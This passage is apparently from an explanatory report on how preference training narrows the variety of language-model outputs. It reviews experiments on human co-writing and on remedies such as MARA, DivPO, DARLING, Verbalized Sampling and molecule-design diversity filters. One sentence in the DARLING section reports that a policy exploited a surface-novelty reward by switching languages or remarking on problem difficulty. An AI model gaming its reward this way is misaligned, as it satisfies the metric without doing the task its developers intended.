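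Later experiments gave people more freedom and more reason to be original. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality.

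Most of the people with AI asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were strikingly similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People's edits restored much of the lost variety. Those who could earn a bonus for originality copied less of the AI's text and wrote more varied pitches, though the technical quality was modestly lower. Stories showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. Even with the bonus, people using AI produced less varied work than people writing alone. More experienced AI users relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar work, so an agency cannot assume that practice will solve the problem.

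The stage at which people contribute also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 stories. Non-experts rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less varied.

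The researchers then gave people one role in each chain and left the rest to AI. When people planned the stories, variety rose and survived the later AI stages, while creativity ratings stayed at the AI level. When people did the revising, variety also rose but the ratings fell. Having people write or review the draft had much less effect on variety. Each arrangement had fewer than 30 chains, so the ranking of roles is tentative. But it suggests that an agency which has AI think of the ideas and people polish them might do better to swap those roles.

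PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes preliminary evidence that people's ideas remain more alike even after they stop using AI. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* cites evidence that an AI partner made individuals more creative on simple tasks but less creative on complex ones, where they became fixed on its suggestions.

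### The case that preference training helps

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures useful variety by counting only differences between answers that are good enough. The researchers gave Llama models and their fine-tuned versions 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and produced an output for every test input. Two valid programs counted as different only if they produced different outputs.

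By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models and models trained only with SFT. Among the valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. But they produced so many more valid programs that they were still more diverse overall.

The evidence for creative writing is weaker, because the researchers did not discard poor stories. An LLM judge rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiplied the two quality ratings by one minus the similarity. Two mediocre stories with quality ratings of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.20. Two good stories with ratings of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.32, despite being much more alike. Preference-tuned models did better than base or SFT models on this combined score, but their stories were much less varied when quality was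 ignored. The result also depends on the judge's preferences, which may resemble those of the tuned models.

Readers often prefer what tuned models write. Raters favoured the all-AI stories in the chain experiment, and an LLM judge nearly always preferred the final Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's. *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that this preference is why narrowing persists, since the typical single answer improves and the loss of variety shows only across a large collection. But Padmakumar and He's writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so they did not seem to find the tuned model more useful.

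Which model suits an agency better may depend on how many drafts the agency has time to check. Suppose a fifth of a base model's slogans are usable and each has a different idea, while 90% of a tuned model's slogans are usable but draw equally on only 12 ideas. From 20 drafts, the agency would get about four usable ideas from the base model and nine or ten from the tuned one. From 200 drafts, it would get about 40 from the base model and no more than 12 from the tuned one. However, it would have to reject about 160 of the base model's slogans.

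## Ways to keep variety, and when consistency is better

An organisation that trains a model has to decide how much the model's answers to the same request should vary. If a lawyer submits the same contract twice and the model flags an unlimited liability clause only once, one of the reviews is wrong. But if an advertising agency asks for twenty slogans and gets one idea in twenty wordings, the answers vary too little.

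### A test for when variety helps

An organisation can show an expert several good answers to one request and ask whether it would matter if the model gave a different one each time. The model should be consistent if the expert would call the difference a fault, and should offer real alternatives if the expert would want to see several answers before choosing. Variety is useful when there is more than one good answer and a person or an automatic test chooses among them.

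| Task | Several good answers? | Does anyone choose among them? | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging risky clauses | Rarely | No | Consistency |
| Explaining a bank fee | Yes | No, each customer sees one | Consistency |
| Writing code that must pass tests | Often | Yes, the tests do | Variety while searching |
| Slogans, research ideas, new molecules | Yes | Yes | Variety |
| Treatments on which physicians disagree | Yes | Yes, doctor and patient | One consistent answer that sets out the options |

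Karouzos and colleagues also think the effect of narrowing depends on the task. They consider it mostly helpful when it removes faulty code, and most harmful in creative writing and on questions of contested values.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on questions that invite common misconceptions. For every model, the most common of 16 answers was correct less often than a single answer, because the models kept repeating the misconception. A firm should therefore test a contract reviewer for accuracy as well as consistency.

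If one model has to do both kinds of work, preserving variety in training is safer, because a varied model is easy to make consistent later. At a temperature of zero, it will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. It may still change its answer when a lawyer rewords the request, so a test of consistency should include rewordings.

### What to measure before and after training

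To check for lost variety, an organisation could take 50 real requests and have the starting model and the trained model answer each one 16 times with the same settings. Experts who don't know which model wrote each answer would discard the poor ones and group the rest by idea. Comparing how many different good ideas each model produced per request would show whether training had removed anything useful. For a task that needs consistency, the experts would instead count how often repeated and reworded requests lead to the same conclusion, and how often that conclusion is right.

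Automatic measures need fewer resources and can run throughout training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking entropy, the share of word sequences that are unique, and the spread of rewards. If all three fall together, the model is collapsing.

However, variety can disappear without these numbers changing. The wording of Olmo 3's answers stayed varied while their meaning narrowed. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in image generators. These models build an image in steps and add random noise of a preset strength at each one. The policy's entropy depends only on that strength, so training cannot change it. Yet after reinforcement learning, the portraits or living rooms that the models produced for each prompt looked alike. A language model's entropy can fall, so it is more informative, but it still does not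 show whether users would notice a difference between two answers.

### More varied teachers and raters

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to take their example answers from more than one or two models. Their evidence is that Olmo 3's Instruct model regained a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost, probably because it learned from more sources. This was not a controlled test, since Instruct started from the Think model, but the advice is easy to follow. A firm that uses one model to draft all its chosen answers could use models from several companies instead.

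There is less evidence on whether a wider range of raters would help. Pooling their choices into one score would still favour the majority, so an organisation would probably have to record who made each choice and train separate reward models for groups that consistently disagree. It could also show raters several answers at once and ask which one adds something new, since raters are never asked this when they compare two answers.

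### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the best possible policy makes all good answers equally likely. Their method is called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Developers first set a threshold for what counts as a good answer. In each batch, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good answer y gets a new one:

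new reward = r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the earlier example, the reference model solved a problem by a standard method 60% of the time and by an unusual but valid method 4% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the reward for a correct answer is 1, the unusual method's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log(0.60/0.04), or 1.27. This cancels the standard method's 15-to-1 advantage, so the best policy uses each method half the time.

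When a model had to pick 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often, unlike the ordinary runs. The results were less clear when the researchers trained a small Qwen chat model on real user requests. They tested MARA with the usual KL penalty and with one averaged over the reference model's answers.

| | Before training | GRPO | MARA, usual penalty | MARA, other penalty |
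|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, by a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Distinct answers per prompt | 4.01 | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Variety of wording | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Variety of meaning (embedding distance) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of wording, but embedding distance was no higher than with GRPO. The average number of distinct answers also rose, though each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so even the largest gain is uncertain.

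MARA takes about two extra lines of code and no extra model. But the bonus is multiplied by β, so it disappears if developers drop the KL penalty, which is common in recent training recipes. The bonus could also make over-optimisation worse. If a reward model mistakenly gives a bizarre answer a high score, MARA adds to that score because the answer is rare.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome appears. This makes good outcomes likely in proportion to their rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 would appear 60% and 40% of the time. Developers then no longer need a KL penalty to prevent collapse, and can use it only to keep the policy near the reference model. The method requires software that can recognise when two answers have the same outcome, which is easy for numbers but hard for legal memos.

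### Choosing unusual answers for preference pairs

Developers who use DPO can keep the algorithm and change the pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, call their version DivPO:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Software puts the highest-scoring answers in one pool and the lowest-scoring in another. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the cut-off is 30%, the pools contain answers that score at least 7 and at most 3.
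3. The most unusual answer in the high pool becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the low pool becomes the rejected one.

When asked to invent people, Llama 3.1 8B named more than 10% of them Astrid. On average, 24% of the names, cities and jobs it gave were unique. Ordinary DPO, with new answers generated during training, reduced this to 9%, while training with diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) instead raised it to 54% with no loss of quality.

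DivPO increased variety less in longer text. When the model listed five words for a story, DivPO produced 75% more unique words than DPO, and the reward was 6% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then gave each model's words to the original Llama, which wrote one-paragraph stories from them. Stories based on DivPO's words contained only 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's. All these tests counted words or attributes and did not measure whether the plots differed.

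DivPO needs no new expert labels, but it needs a reward model and a lot of sampling. For the five-word task, the researchers generated 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles. Those 500,000 answers took little compute because each was only five words long, but generating as many legal memos would take far more.

### Rewarding answers that differ from the others

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward variety of meaning directly. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to each prompt from the policy and uses a classifier trained on human judgements to identify which are equivalent. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

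Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. If each has a quality score of 0.9, its reward is 0.6, and a joke with a quality score of 0.7 that differs from the other three gets a higher reward.

Li and colleagues compared DARLING with GRPO and DivPO, using Llama 3.1 8B and a learned reward model:

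| Training | Win rate on general requests | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers in this experiment, but hardly changed the number in the one by GX-Chen and colleagues. Both teams used 10,000 prompts from the same collection of chats, with different starting models and reward models. A specialised project could therefore lose very little variety or a lot, and its developers can't know which without testing.

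DARLING preserved variety and improved quality. On competition mathematics, it beat GRPO by 2 to 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by 8 to 10 points with 128 attempts. Li and colleagues think more varied answers helped the model discover better ones during training. Part of the benefit depended on removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers per prompt.

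How difference is measured also matters. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings reduced the number of distinct answers to 3.59. On mathematics, the policy learned to exploit the reward by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

One reason for caution about the main result is that the benchmark that counts distinct answers relies on the same human annotations as DARLING's classifier, so the policy may have learned to produce answers which that classifier labels as different. Another is that the model can follow instructions less closely after training. When a user who wanted a leather wallet asked for one shop and no explanation, the original Llama 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice), but added a long justification each time.

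A law firm would probably need its own classifier, because a general one might treat two liability clauses as equivalent when they divide the risk differently. Li and colleagues had a language model label the training pairs for mathematics, but lawyers might have to label at least some of the legal ones.

Some newer methods let users choose when they want variety, which would suit an organisation with some tasks that need variety and others that need consistency. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that call up different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of that name, gives developers similar control and reports that it preserves diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

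### Molecule design

Chemists have dealt with the loss of variety since at least 2017, when researchers introduced REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. It trains a chemical language model, which writes molecules as text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. The model first learns from known molecules, and reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to write molecules that score highly.

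A model fine-tuned to generate high-scoring molecules tends to repeat itself because similar molecules usually have similar scores. Once it finds a good molecule, it also gets good scores for versions with one atom changed, so training makes the whole family more likely and the model explores less. This is a serious problem because the scores are only rough predictions, and a hundred near-identical molecules may all fail in the laboratory for the same reason.

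A diversity filter discourages repetition. It stores the high-scoring molecules found so far and groups them by scaffold, the core of rings and connecting atoms that remains when the side groups are removed. Once a group reaches a set size, such as 25, any further molecule with that scaffold scores zero, which pushes the policy towards other scaffolds. Unlike DARLING, which compares an answer only with others written at the same time, the filter takes account of high-scoring molecules from the whole run. However, it can reject a molecule that is better than any already in its group, and a trivial change to a ring may count as a new scaffold.

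An advertising agency could build a similar filter that gives no reward for ideas it has already used. This filter would be less reliable, because software can work out a molecule's scaffold exactly but can only estimate whether two slogans share an idea.

GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT and had each run score 10,000 molecules. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, general suitability as a drug, and whether software could find a way to make the molecule. In a harder version, every step of the synthesis had to use one common type of reaction. The table gives averages over five runs. The last two columns count molecules that differ substantially in structure from one another.

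| Task and minimum score | Unique molecules, REINVENT | Unique molecules, with MARA | Different structures, REINVENT | Different structures, with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactions, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| Any reactions, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| One reaction type, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| One reaction type, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more unique molecules but no greater range of structures. At the higher threshold, only about six of the nearly 1,800 unique molecules were substantially different. Counting unique molecules is therefore a surface measure of variety, like counting unique words. The advantage also depended on the settings. When the researchers doubled one of REINVENT's parameters, MARA found fewer unique molecules than REINVENT alone in three of the four comparisons.

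### Higher temperature, and asking for several answers

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers from a trained model, because it makes unlikely tokens more likely. But it does so at every token, including those where the alternatives are mistakes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 100-token answer has a 90% chance of containing none. At a temperature of 1.5, the risk per token rises to about 1%, and that chance falls to 37%. Lanchantin and colleagues saw quality decline sharply when they raised the temperature for generating invented people. In the DARLING experiments, the GRPO model did not match DARLING's combination of quality and variety at any temperature between 0.2 and 1.2.

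Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt instead. It asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues proposed it to get around raters' bias towards familiar text. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but produces a range of jokes when asked for a distribution. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage.

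| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

People also noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of poems at 1.90 with ordinary prompts, 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. Pairs of stories, which they compared by plot, scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, and pairs of jokes scored 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones and lost less quality. Users can get more variety by asking for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01.

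Asking for a list accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain in the table. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no reliable benefit from adding probabilities. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, a plain request covered 92.8% of them, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. A different wording of that prompt reached 87.2%, and with Llama 8B it did slightly better than a plain list. A plain list is therefore the better option for an agency to try first. Neither kind of list is practical for long documents, since five 20-page reports will not fit comfortably in one response.

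### Can sampling recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training cannot address the loss of variety on their own. Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and conclude that trained models keep much of their original range.

The evidence for the first view is narrower than its conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning and found that diversity generally stayed low. They also cite work showing that changing the temperature cannot restore what training removed, but they did not ask the models for several answers at once. *Anchored Policy Optimization* goes further, arguing that once reinforcement learning suppresses a valid way of solving a problem, the model can never recover it. However, this claim is about further training, and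 an answer that has become very unlikely for one prompt may still be likely for another.

Most of the disagreement about lost variety probably arises because a policy gives a separate distribution of answers for each prompt. "Tell me a joke" can produce the same joke every time, while "tell me five jokes" produces five different ones. Changing the language in which a model reasons can have a similar effect, and *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages raises the maximum variety that repeated sampling can reach. At least some of the missing variety is therefore still in the model.

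How much variety remains is less certain. A trained model may recover two thirds of the average distance between answers without recovering two thirds of the base model's ideas, because the new answers may differ in other ways. A better test would be to collect the good approaches a base model finds, then check which of them the trained model includes when asked for a list. Until someone does this for a specialised model, an organisation can try list prompts before paying for retraining. It doesn't need to retrain if experts find enough different good ideas in the lists.

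### Which remedies have had only surface tests

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Deepest evidence that it adds or keeps variety |
|---|---|---|
| More varied teachers | Answers from several models | Embedding distance, without a controlled test |
| MARA | Almost none | Wording and unique molecules, with an uncertain gain in distinct answers |
| DivPO | Many sampled answers per prompt | Word and attribute counts in its own tests, and distinct answers in a later one |
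| DARLING | A classifier for each field | Distinct answers, according to a related classifier |
| Verbalized Sampling | Longer responses | Embedding distance and human ratings |

The original tests of DivPO used only surface measures, and MARA's clearest gains were also in surface variety. DARLING and Verbalized Sampling have better evidence, but it comes from general-purpose models and mostly short answers. Only the human raters of Verbalized Sampling judged whether stories had different plots, and asking the model for a plain list hardly improved their ratings. None of these tests measured emotional arcs, which can become less varied even under training designed to preserve variety. A publisher would have to check the arcs by reading a batch of stories side by side.
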